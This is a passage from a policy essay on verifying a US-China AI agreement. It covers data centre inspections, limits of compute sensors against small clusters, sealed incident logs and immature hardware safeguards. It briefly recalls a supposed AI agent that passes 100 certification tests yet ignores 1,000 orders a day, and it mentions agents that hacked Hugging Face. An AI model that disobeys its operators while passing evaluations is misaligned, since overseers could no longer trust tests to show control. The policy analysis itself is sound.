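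Visits to data centres need less new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers. The top level, which the scheme's designers say is not yet feasible, includes short-notice visits, destroying sample chips to examine them, and constant monitoring for deception. China has accepted chemical weapons inspectors, who posed no threat to its deterrent, so inspections could more plausibly begin at a civilian data centre than at a military one.

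These methods would help most with the deployment pledge and much less with the pledges about cyberattacks, because an attacker may need only a small amount of computing power. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors' sensors that measure total use to within 2 percent could miss the work of 200 chips. If eight chips could run one copy of a model, and each copy could direct 28 agents, those 200 chips could run 700 agents, as many as hacked Hugging Face. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They think on-chip features and devices that record traffic between chips might catch small uses of the largest models, but sensors and staff interviews probably would not.

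Secret data centres create a similar gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that an agreement would find nearly all the large ones but might miss small ones. It proposes monitoring the large clusters closely, since a cheat would want to use them too. Inspectors could also review training data for banned material, but methods for proving which data a developer used need more research.

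Monitoring AI chips would be almost useless for verifying the launch pledge. A program that sends a launch order could run on one old computer, and no country would let foreigners search its command bunkers to check for it. Officers could describe their procedures or invite observers to an exercise, but a government could stage both. Whistleblowers are the remaining possibility, but an officer in China's missile force would take an extreme risk by speaking to foreigners.

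Records that a developer cannot alter later could give some support to a pledge to report incidents. If a large data centre kept sealed logs and investigators suspected it of hiding an accident, both governments could agree to open the logs for the days in question. Nobody has shown that this would work between rivals. The two governments would also have to agree in advance on when either could ask to open them, which is close to the threshold question they have not yet settled.

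Much of the rest is also unproven. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the chip features, recording devices and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress on them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate of "several years" for one family of hardware safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sensibly assumes that well-resourced governments would try to cheat. Catching them would be much harder than catching a careless company. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines only the technical feasibility of chip tracking, inspections and export controls, not the legal and sovereignty objections that Beijing would be likely to raise.

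Even perfect inspection would only show that a model had passed the agreed tests, and those tests might not measure control. Baker and colleagues describe how to write rules that achieve their purpose as an open problem. In the earlier example, an inspector could truthfully certify the agent after 100 tests, and it would still ignore 1,000 orders a day.

Some steps could begin without new hardware. Independent evaluators can already test Chinese models whose weights are public, and a company with a closed model could let an evaluator test it under a confidentiality agreement. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has suggested that governments start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. Beijing and Washington could also publish the threshold for reporting an incident and name the offices that will answer the calls, without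 revealing a model, a data centre or a military programme.
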